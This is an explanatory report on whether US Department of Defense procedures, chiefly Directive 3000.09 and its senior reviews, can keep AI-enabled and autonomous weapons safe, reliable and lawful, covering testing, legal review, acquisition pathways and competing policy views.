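# Whether Department of Defense Procedures Can Ensure Safe, Reliable and Lawful AI-Enabled Weapons

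## The claim that existing procedures are enough, and the law behind it

The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, has long-standing procedures for buying, testing and legally reviewing its weapons. Some of those weapons now contain artificial intelligence (AI), such as software trained on examples to recognize a tank in a video feed, and some weapons can select and attack a target without further human action. Officials, engineers and lawyers disagree about whether these procedures can keep such weapons safe, reliable and lawful.

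In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) concluded that existing Department of Defense procedures can ensure safe, reliable and lawful AI-enabled weapons. Congress had created NSCAI through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 and asked it how the country should advance AI for its security, and what risks and ethical problems military use would bring. According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners, a mix of technologists, business executives, academics and national security professionals, who reached consensus on the text. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the chair. NSCAI's published membership list also includes Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services and two nominees of James Mattis, a former secretary of defense.

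### The judgment and its conditions

In the report's fourth chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021), the commissioners wrote that the department's existing procedures are "capable of ensuring" two things: that the AI-enabled and autonomous weapons the country fields are safe and reliable, and that its forces use them in keeping with IHL. IHL is international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. The US military usually calls it the law of war.

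In the judgment just before this one, NSCAI held that people can use such weapons lawfully provided that a human commander or operator authorizes the use and the weapons are "properly designed and tested". The judgment about procedures is in effect a promise that the department will meet both conditions.

The commissioners reasoned that once a person has authorized an attack on a target or a group of targets, the weapon can complete the remaining steps alone and the person stays accountable. How often a person must give authorization depends on the setting. A weapon that spends a long time over a city, where the scene changes quickly, may need more frequent authorization than a similar one underwater. The commissioners rejected a rule that a person must approve every step as "neither realistic nor desirable", partly because commanders might turn to cruder, unguided weapons that kill more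 bystanders.

### The commission's reasons

Most of the reasons concern rules and institutions. Lawyers review every weapon the department fields, and a standing Law of War Working Group examines the legality of new means of warfare. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, adds requirements for testing and for approval by senior officials. Lawyers also work alongside operational commanders at several levels and advise them on the use of force. The commissioners also cited the AI ethical principles the department adopted in 2020 and what they called its demonstrated commitment to minimizing civilian casualties and learning from its mistakes.

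Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The commissioners wrote that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes IHL, had "lauded" the strength and transparency of the US system of legal review. Their endnote cites a footnote in a 2006 ICRC guide. The passage they quote lists the United States among eight countries that had a review mechanism and had given the ICRC its founding documents. That shows the mechanism exists but is hardly praise for how well it works, and the guide came six years before the department had any directive on autonomous weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Schmidt chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020, while the board was drafting the ethical principles. The commission's confidence therefore rested partly on a text that its own chair had overseen. The chapter contains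 no test results for an AI-enabled weapon and no account of how the procedures had dealt with one.

The same commissioners sounded much less sure three chapters later, in NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. They wrote that the testing used for traditional systems "is not sufficient" to assure that AI will perform as intended, and that the government would need "an entirely new type" of testing. The two chapters are consistent if "existing procedures" means the framework of reviews and approvals, into which better tests will fit as engineers invent them. The weapons chapter does refer readers to the later one for the changes. But if "existing" includes the tests as they stood in 2021, the commission contradicted itself. *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* (2021), a response published that same month in the online law and policy journal Just Security, pointed to the dangers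 the commission itself had named, including system failures, unknown interactions between such weapons in combat, and a pace of war that leaves less time to de-escalate.

### Four claims in one sentence

The judgment combines four claims that need different evidence: that the weapons are safe, that they are reliable, that people will use them lawfully, and that the procedures *ensure* all of this.

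Reliability has the clearest official definition. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security, defines it as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". The conditions matter because a target recognizer that works over open desert may fail in a snow-covered town. The memorandum uses separate terms for performance that holds up outside the intended conditions (robustness) and for the ability to monitor and correct a system (controllability).

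The commissioners did not define "safe". A workable definition comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012, as amended in 2017), the version in force when they wrote. One of its stated purposes was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning attacks that nobody meant to make. Safety is different from reliability. A missile whose motor often fails to ignite is unreliable, though the failures may endanger no one. A drone that hits every truck its crew target is reliable even when the crew commit a crime by targeting trucks full of food aid. Lawfulness depends on what people do with a weapon on a given day, so inspecting the weapon alone cannot establish it.

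"Ensure" is a stronger word than the directive's "minimize". If it means "guarantee", the judgment is false of any weapon, even a rifle. A fairer reading is that the procedures catch bad weapons before troops get them, often enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. That leaves open how low the risk has to be, a question the commissioners raise in their chapter on testing: "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?"

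The commission also wrote "capable of ensuring", which is weaker than "do ensure". A procedure can be adequate as written while the people responsible for it skip steps or lack the staff to carry it out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the department's AI work. According to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, officials said that AI weapons and projects under development do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported from the GAO's findings that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026. The guidelines cover far more than weapons, and failure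 to follow them does not prove that weapon reviews are lax. A defender of the commission could add that the procedures would work if the department followed and staffed them. That may be true, but it would not protect people from a weapon that lacked the reviewers to check it.

Which procedures count as "existing" also depends on the date. The commission judged the 2012 directive, which the department reissued in January 2023. NSPM-11, signed on June 5, 2026, ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the one to examine.

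### What the law requires

Three rules of IHL matter most when someone attacks a target.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian property, and to aim attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Suppose one pickup truck is carrying a mortar crew and another is carrying farm workers. Soldiers may attack only the first. Software that correctly labels both vehicles "truck" does not help them decide which one they may attack.

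*Proportionality* forbids an attack that would cause incidental civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker expects. Collapsing a full apartment block with a bomb to kill one sniper on its roof would very likely break this rule, but dropping the same bomb on a large ammunition depot with one civilian watchman inside very likely would not. The law provides no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and the NSCAI chapter leaves that judgment to a human commander.

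*Precautions in attack* are the steps that planners and commanders must take to spare civilians. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty the United States has signed but not ratified, states them most fully. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. A commander planning to strike a headquarters beside a market would check recent imagery to confirm that the enemy still uses the building, pick a small warhead, strike at night when the stalls are empty, and cancel if a crowd gathers. The duty to cancel is hard to meet if the commander launched the weapon an hour earlier and can no longer communicate with it.

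These duties fall on people and states. A weapon cannot comply with IHL, violate it or stand trial, so "a weapon that complies with IHL" is shorthand for a weapon that people can use within the rules. The commissioners agreed that some person must answer for how engineers build and test an autonomous weapon and for what it does in combat. In an endnote, they called the commander clearly accountable when a properly designed and tested system correctly carries out the commander's intent. For a system that does something else, they said only that states must design, test and use such weapons properly and have procedures that secure individual accountability, so accountability in those cases still depends on the procedures.

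The commissioners also expected AI to help people obey the law. They cited a 2018 study by Larry Lewis for CNA, a research organization, which indicated that about half of the incidents in which US forces killed or injured civilians in Afghanistan resulted from misidentified targets. Better recognition software could prevent some of those mistakes. The figure shows how much room there is for improvement, but not whether any particular software identifies targets better than the soldiers did.

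### Which weapons the judgment is about

The commission discussed "AI-enabled and autonomous" weapons together, but the two terms describe different properties. US policy further divides autonomy by the operator's role.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled weapon system | AI software performs a function such as detecting, identifying or tracking targets, whether or not a person picks the target | The quadcopters Ukraine flew against Russian airfields in June 2025 |
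| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Engages only the targets or specific target groups an operator has selected | Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that dives into its target and explodes |
| Autonomous weapon system | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | An autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop an engagement | The Altius drone, as its maker Anduril markets it |
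| Decision-support system | Software that proposes or ranks targets or plans for people and fires nothing itself | Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting software |

The weapon examples come from Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Harpy and the Ukrainian quadcopters show why autonomy and AI need separate names. Harpy could detect and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. A weapon can home in on a radar's signal without any machine learning. The quadcopters used computer vision to identify and prioritize targets and could correct their flight after losing contact with the pilot, but they were semi-autonomous by the US definition because operators had picked the final target groups on their screens.

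Russia's V2U drone reportedly has both properties. Ukrainian intelligence has described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack a target when jamming cuts off radio control. Analysts disagree about how autonomous it is. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says Russia has come closest to true end-to-end autonomy with the V2U, but that nobody has fielded it yet.

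A single weapon can also move between categories depending on how it is used. Anduril advertises the Altius as a drone that can execute the whole mission while an operator "on the loop" supervises. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final decision to engage, and a force that uses the drone that way is using a semi-autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the department's categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets and have little to do with technical sophistication. Some ordinary "fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous.

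Maven, by contrast, is software that the military built for intelligence and targeting, according to CSIS. The deputy secretary of defense made it a formal program of record in March 2026. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article by scholars at Georgetown University and the University of Iowa, would call a weapon AI-enabled if its users rely on such software. It applies the term wherever AI enters the targeting process, on the ground that a machine's earlier output shapes what the final decision-maker believes about the scene. The scholars have a point about influence, but a separate name for decision support is still useful because rules for weapons may not cover software that fires nothing.

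The distinction between AI and autonomy matters for review because the two raise different concerns. Autonomy raises the question of whether a person exercised judgment over a particular attack, while learned software raises the question of how the system will behave in situations that no one tested. The second concern remains even when a person picks every target. The department requires extra approval from senior officials mainly on the basis of autonomy, so a weapon that relies heavily on AI may never need it.

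### The four layers of procedure

The commission's claim rests on four layers of procedure that do most of their work before a weapon reaches a battlefield.

- **Acquisition.** Officials define what the weapon must do, contract for it, and decide at set points whether the program continues.
- **Testing.** Engineers check the weapon during development, and typical users then try it under realistic conditions, with an office independent of the buyers overseeing that later stage.
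- **Legal review.** Lawyers examine, before the department acquires or fields the weapon, whether troops can use it lawfully.
- **Senior review.** Top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

The Department of Defense says it requires testing, reviews and management oversight for every weapon, and describes the senior review as "something more" for autonomous weapons that are not specifically exempted. These procedures directly address whether a weapon is safe and reliable. They can also establish that lawful use is possible, but whether a given attack is lawful depends on the commander who orders it, the crew who carry it out and the lawyers who advise them.

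## How the Pentagon approves a weapon that can select targets

Of the four layers, only senior review exists specifically for autonomous weapons. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* sets the rules for that review and adds design and testing requirements to those that apply to every weapon. The version in force appears to be the one that took effect on January 25, 2023.

### Which text is in force

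Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the original directive in November 2012. That summer the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, had urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as the Federation of American Scientists noted. The directive gave developers a route to approval and banned no class of weapon. The department revised it in 2023. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". He also called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The revision reflected advances in AI, created a working group to support the reviewers, and clarified each office's role.

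Another revision has been overdue since September 3, when the 90 days allowed by NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum on AI, ended. The new text has to follow a policy with two aims that can conflict. In the same section, the White House told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to test AI systems rigorously and keep them reliable and controllable. It also gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

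The order drew unusual attention to what NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* called a relatively obscure document. A week after the president signed the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a hurried rewrite and asked how the department would offset them if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. A Just Security article favored tightening the existing definitions, while CSIS proposed that the definition of an autonomous weapon also cover the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets.

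The department may have finished a new version without releasing it, although it cleared the 2023 text for public release.

### What the directive requires before anyone signs

Most of the directive applies to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. Its central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The glossary does not define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government has described it as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and settings. The rule requires people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but it does not require manual control. A commander who chooses the search area, the time and the type of target could meet that standard without seeing the particular target. A Senate committee's draft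 bill would write the phrase into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Engineers must put the weapon's hardware and software through verification and validation, then realistic developmental and operational testing. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must also show that it is robust and will complete an attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must end the attack or get more input from its operator. If jamming has cut the radio link, it must end the attack.

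The directive defines "failure" broadly, covering operator mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as coding errors and broken parts. If a plywood model of a radar fools a sensor that is working as designed, that counts as a failure. This definition is demanding because it makes developers responsible for much of what an enemy might do. The goal for minimizing failure is more modest, which is to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive explicitly rejects the lowest possible risk as the aim, since a weapon could achieve that by never attacking anything.

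This passage supports the weaker reading of the commission's word "ensure", but the directive gives no number for what is acceptable. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and it ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended attack. Two panels of officials could reasonably reach different decisions from the same test results.

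The weapon's interface must be understandable to operators, show the weapon's status, and distinguish the operator's actions from the system's. It must also provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment and use the weapon lawfully. They must also periodically review training and tactics so that operators know the limits of the weapon's autonomy under realistic conditions.

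If a weapon contains AI, its design and use must also be consistent with the five ethical principles the department adopted in 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Some of these translate into fairly concrete engineering requirements. "Traceable" calls for data sources and design procedures that people can audit, and "governable" calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. "Equitable" commits the department to deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias, but it is harder to say what would meet that standard for a radar seeker.

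Testing continues after a weapon passes its initial operational test. When engineers change the software, they must check that critical safety features still work and look for any new *operating state*. A state is what the system is doing at a given moment, such as searching, tracking or diving. Engineers record which states can lead to which others in a *state transition matrix*. Suppose an update allows a drone that has lost its target to go straight back to attacking, when it previously had to return to searching. Even if all the safety features still work, the drone can now do something that nobody has tested. Under the directive, DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, may require another operational test of the whole system when the matrix changes.

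### The two senior reviews

Unless an exemption applies, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon at each of two reviews. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer, take part in both. The third official is different at each review because the department separates research from buying.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
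|---|---|---|
| Other signatory | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design has the features commanders and operators need to exercise it | Demonstrations of the system, its interfaces and the training show that they can |
| Time, area and other limits | The design keeps attacks within them, or ends the attack or consults the operator | No separate item |
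| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned way of using it account for the risk | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safety and security features are in place, along with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
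| AI principles | Plans exist for following them | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
| Training and interface | Considered as part of the design | Training is adequate and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Officials review a design and a set of plans before development, then review mostly results before fielding. This order is sensible, but the fielding checklist has no separate item for the risk to non-targets or for limits on time and area. Officials should still learn about both from the test results and the legal review. A separate item would have required them to confirm that the finished weapon performs as designed.

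For the largest programs, "formal development" begins at Milestone B, when officials commit to engineering a product. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review at the end of the phase in which engineers mature the technology. A company may therefore have built and flown prototypes before any senior official looks at the design. The directive requires both the development review and the fielding review when the department will develop a weapon and then field it, which implies that a finished weapon bought from a manufacturer may need only the fielding review.

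"Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, "regardless of the acquisition approach", so it includes prototypes. A unit may try out an unapproved drone in an exercise, but its commander may not keep the drone and take it to war.

The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the three signatories. Its members represent the under secretaries for policy, acquisition and research, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI office, the director of operational test and evaluation, and several parts of the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or active-duty service members, which excludes contractors. Neither the test director nor the general counsel signs the approval, so the signatories could approve a weapon despite the test director's doubts, but they would still have to verify that the required testing had taken place.

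A flowchart in the directive shows which weapons need senior review. Developers check whether an earlier approval already covers the weapon, whether it is intended to operate only semi-autonomously, and whether it qualifies for an exemption. Most exemptions are for defensive systems that an operator supervises. If none of these applies, the weapon goes to senior review. If approval is refused, the flowchart ends at a box reading "Do not develop or field the system."

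The military service that wants the weapon makes the initial classification. It can ask the working group whether the weapon needs a review, but the directive does not require it to. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that department guidance requires a written record when a service decides that a weapon is exempt. A record allows someone to find a mistake later, but it does not give the working group a chance to object beforehand. The process therefore depends heavily on the service describing the weapon's intended use accurately.

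### Where the reviews fit in ordinary acquisition

Senior approval lets a program proceed but does not fund or manage it. The program must also go through the department's acquisition system, which since 2020 has offered several pathways. These differ widely in how much testing comes before troops receive the weapon.

*Major capability acquisition* is the standard route for large, costly systems. Engineers mature the technology, officials approve formal development at Milestone B and production at Milestone C, and testers follow a master plan throughout. Federal law bars a major program from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing and DOT&E has reported on the results. This route is the most thorough and the slowest, often taking many years.

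*Urgent capability acquisition* is for needs that arise during a conflict, and it aims to deliver equipment in under two years. Testers fit their work to the time available, concentrating on whether the equipment is safe and useful enough to send, and they tell commanders about its known limitations. Some evaluation may wait until troops already have the equipment.

The *middle tier of acquisition* skips the standard milestones and covers rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, each limited to about five years. Rapid prototyping still requires a demonstration in an operational environment, and a unit can keep a successful prototype as a working weapon.

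The *software pathway* is meant to deliver usable software within a year and update it at least annually, relying heavily on automated tests. It can cover software embedded in a weapon, and some of that code may now come from AI tools. A department instruction in force since September 8, 2026 treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Developers must also record the models and significant datasets they used, which would help investigators trace a fault.

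A service cannot avoid senior review under Directive 3000.09 by choosing a faster acquisition route. The directive's testing rules apply "regardless of the acquisition pathway", and its definition of fielding includes middle-tier programs and prototypes. A faster route can, however, mean much less outside scrutiny of a weapon's tests, because DOT&E approves operational test plans only for major programs and others on its oversight list. In February 2026 that list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, even though the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its work on them.

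Many of those 110 efforts do not involve autonomous weapons. The services also have their own test organizations, which are separate from the offices that buy the weapons, and DOT&E is represented on the working group for any weapon that reaches senior review. But for a program that is not on the list, the three signatories may have to rely on a test that the service planned, ran and judged itself.

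GAO has found weaknesses in the testing rules too. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations for updating the department's test policies so that troops could get weapons sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). GAO was concerned about slow testing as much as lax testing, and better test methods might help with both. The department also agreed with GAO's recommendation to require officials to collect lessons systematically from its AI purchases. Without such a requirement, a program office buying a target recognizer might not learn what went wrong with the previous one.

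The organizations that buy these weapons are also changing. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had created a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems who answers directly to the department's leadership. A later memo is meant to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The department also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 1, 2027. Officials intended to confer with Congress by the end of 2026 about giving the command acquisition powers, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the command memo.

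The 2023 directive applies to the whole department, but it makes the military departments, the defense agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for testing weapons and submitting them for senior review. Other combatant commanders are responsible only for how they use the weapons. If the new Autonomous Warfare Command starts buying its own weapons, an updated directive would need to assign responsibility for submitting them for review.

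### An imagined radar-hunting drone

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. A crew will launch it from a truck toward an area 10 miles across, where it will search for signals from enemy air-defense radars for up to 40 minutes. When it detects a signal, it will use a camera and a trained image recognizer to confirm the target, and then attack. The crew chooses the area, the time and the types of radar, and the drone selects the individual radar to attack.

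To classify the drone, the Army starts with a written description of how crews will use it. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. "Any radar of these three types" is also a class of targets rather than a specific group, so the drone is autonomous. It would be semi-autonomous if the crew had already located one radar battery and sent the drone to home in on it. A drone with both modes is reviewed as autonomous. This drone attacks enemy positions with lethal force and does not defend a base, so none of the exemptions applies.

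**Evidence for the development review.** The Army would need to produce roughly the following before formal development:

- For human judgment, a mock-up of the planning screen. It should show what the commander will know about the search area, including nearby hospitals and civilian airports, and which limits the commander can set.
- For time and area, design documents for the boundary and the timer. They have to cover a drone that loses satellite navigation and no longer knows where it is. If it cannot reach the crew, it must abandon the attack, perhaps by flying to a preset disposal point or disabling its warhead.
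- For non-targets, an analysis of what else in the area emits similar signals or looks similar on camera. Weather radars and air-traffic radars are the obvious candidates. A rule that signal and image must agree would reduce the risk, and the analysis should estimate by how much.
- For failures, a hazard analysis listing what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad the result would be, along with protections against tampering and hacking.
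- For testing, a plan naming the terrain, the weather, the decoys and the jamming that testers will use, and explaining why those conditions resemble the places where the Army expects to fight.
- For the AI principles, a plan for recording where the training images came from and for switching off a drone that misbehaves.
- A preliminary legal review.

The three officials then decide whether to approve the design and plans. At this point, they have seen little evidence of how the finished drone behaves.

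**Developmental testing.** Engineers measure how often the recognizer finds each type of radar and how often it mistakes something else for one. They can do this cheaply by flying the sensor, without a warhead, on a crewed aircraft over a range where they have placed real radars, decoys and civilian equipment. They also test the software in simulation, attack it as a hacker would, and deliberately trigger the faults listed in the hazard analysis. For example, if the drone is supposed to abort its attack when navigation fails, they must make navigation fail during a dive. The directive also requires proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data, so the team might add an unfamiliar radar and time how long the update takes.

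In operational testing, soldiers like those who will use the drone plan and fly missions against a team playing the enemy. The opposing team should be free to switch its radars off, move them, place them beside civilian buildings or jam the drone. Testers record both what the drone attacked and what the soldiers believed it would attack. If crews regularly draw search areas that include a civilian airport because the map is hard to read, the weapon has a problem even if its target recognition is excellent.

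For the fielding review, the Army submits the test reports, the training course and its results, the operating manual, the completed legal review, and proof that the finished drone has the safety features in its design. It must also have a monitoring regime ready, with people assigned to notice when conditions change. If the recognizer worked well in desert and scrubland but testers never flew it over snow, the officials could refuse approval, ask for more tests, or approve the drone only for desert and scrubland. Commanders must use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval, so that restriction would bind a commander in the Arctic.

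Suppose that after the drone is fielded, an enemy starts putting its radars on civilian-looking trucks, and the Army retrains the recognizer to find them. Engineers must test the new version and recheck the old safety features. The drone also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures now "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, but the directive provides no measure of "substantially". Adding communications vans to the target list would probably require a new review. A recognizer retrained every two weeks is a harder case, since each update may be small while 20 of them together produce quite a different weapon.

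Monitoring may be the weakest step in practice. GAO surveyed officials working on 10 of the department's AI projects, and Eisner reported that three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. This suggests that program offices may leave monitoring until late, when it is harder to add the data recorders it depends on. It does not show that the department has broken the directive, because some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

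If the Army needed the drone urgently, it would still need most of this evidence, but the tests could be shorter and cover fewer environments and radars. The deputy secretary of defense could also waive the senior review.

### What the public knows about completed reviews

There appears to be no public list of the weapons that officials have reviewed, approved or rejected, and the directive does not require anyone to publish the results of a review. In November 2023 the department was promoting Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and vessels within about two years. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported for the Associated Press that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment.

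The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 requires the department to report regularly to the congressional defense committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The department has a good reason to keep some of this secret. An enemy who learned that officials had approved the imagined drone only for desert, or only against three types of radar, would know how to hide from it. But the secrecy makes the commission's judgment hard to check. If officials have never rejected a weapon, the services may be screening out bad designs early, or the officials may be approving every design they receive. If few weapons have ever reached them, the military might have wanted few autonomous weapons, or developers might be having an operator choose the target partly to avoid the review. A yearly count of weapons submitted,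 approved, rejected and waived would help distinguish these explanations and would reveal very little to an enemy.

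## Four views on whether these procedures are enough

The department publishes little about completed reviews, so outsiders judge the procedures mostly by what the written rules say and by how much they trust the officials who run them. Their positions fall into four broad groups, though few people fit neatly into one. The commission, for example, defended the existing procedures but also asked for a new kind of testing.

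### The procedures are enough

Defenders of the present system first argue that it gives people several chances to catch a mistake. Engineers, typical users, lawyers and senior officials all examine an autonomous weapon before a commander decides where to use it. If each of three independent checks missed one dangerous flaw in five, all three would miss the same flaw only once in 125 cases. In practice the checks are only partly independent, because the lawyers and senior officials both rely heavily on the testers' reports. If the tests never triggered a flaw, the later checks may well miss it too, so the share of flaws that all three miss could be much closer to one in five.

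The case also rests on experience. Since 1980 the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a shipboard gun that can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. Crews have had decades to learn when to let such a system fire automatically, although Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British jet and an American jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This experience is most relevant to other defensive weapons. Few things over open sea resemble an incoming missile, whereas a drone hunting trucks in a town has to distinguish its targets from many harmless vehicles that look like them.

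The US government has argued its position at length in Geneva, where parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. The treaty has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani report that more than 70 states at the March 2026 session wanted a binding rule that people keep "meaningful human control" of a weapon, or judgment and control suited to the context, at every stage of its life. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

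The two phrases would permit different weapons. A commander who studies an area, finds no civilian radars in it and launches a radar-hunting drone has exercised judgment. If jamming then cuts the radio link, no one controls the drone, though the commander's decision may still have been careful.

According to Mako and Al-Thani, American delegates make three arguments every time they speak. The first is that new legal definitions are unnecessary because the law of war already requires human judgment where it matters, in distinguishing civilians from combatants, weighing harm to civilians and taking precautions. The second is that a fixed standard would handicap US forces against enemies who don't follow it. The third is that people remain accountable, because commanders set the limits of a mission, operators monitor it and step in when required, and lawyers review the weapon before it is fielded.

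The delegates also defend the vagueness of "appropriate levels of human judgment" as deliberate. A system shooting down drones over a base under heavy attack may need less human input in real time than a loitering munition in a crowded city. A single rule for both could be too strict to defend the base or dangerously loose for the city.

Command responsibility gives the argument some practical support, because an officer who expects to be held responsible for a weapon's behavior has a reason to restrict the use of a weapon they doubt, or not to use it at all. That incentive depends on the officer knowing enough to doubt the weapon and on investigators looking into what went wrong.

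### The design is sound but needs repair

Reformers accept the framework but want to fix parts of it. They think its known weaknesses are specific enough to repair, and that starting again would discard rules that work. Noah Tan argued in Just Security that the Pentagon's definitions need an update rather than an overhaul, because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS wants the definition to cover more targeting software, while GAO has focused on the department's test policies.

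Mako and Al-Thani belong in this group as well. They see real flexibility in the American approach but doubt that it will survive a long war in which software proposes targets faster than people can check them. In their Lieber Institute article they call for three additions to the present standard:

- Minimum review protocols, which could specify what an operator has to check before approving a target.
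- Greater explainability, so that an operator can see why the software flagged a particular building or person.
- Tiered control, with stricter human involvement for functions that carry more risk. Choosing a person to attack would presumably need more of it than choosing a flight path.

All of these changes could fit into the existing directive, which the department must now review every year, but some are much harder to make than others. Officials can rewrite a definition in a few weeks, whereas better test methods depend on research that may not succeed. If engineers do not know how to predict a target recognizer's behavior in an unfamiliar town, a rule requiring better tests will not solve that problem. A reformer who expects the methods to arrive soon can support fielding weapons under narrow limits in the meantime, but without that expectation has little reason to trust the framework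 for those weapons.

Regular rewriting also carries the risk that worried Senator Gallego, since officials can use the same occasion to loosen the rules.

### Only binding limits will do

A third group holds that no government can adequately restrain itself with rules that it writes, applies and waives. Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School have argued for a treaty since 2012, partly on grounds of accountability. A commander can be guilty of a war crime for ordering an unlawful attack, or for failing to stop one that he or she knew or should have known about. Suppose that an autonomous weapon hits a school because its software behaved in a way nobody foresaw. The department can still name a responsible officer, but a court may have no one to convict, because the commander intended no crime and had no warning, and the engineers followed their instructions.

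They also object in principle to letting a machine decide to kill a person. Better test results would not resolve that objection, because it would apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

In May 2021, the ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the scale of attack. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for similar prohibitions before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

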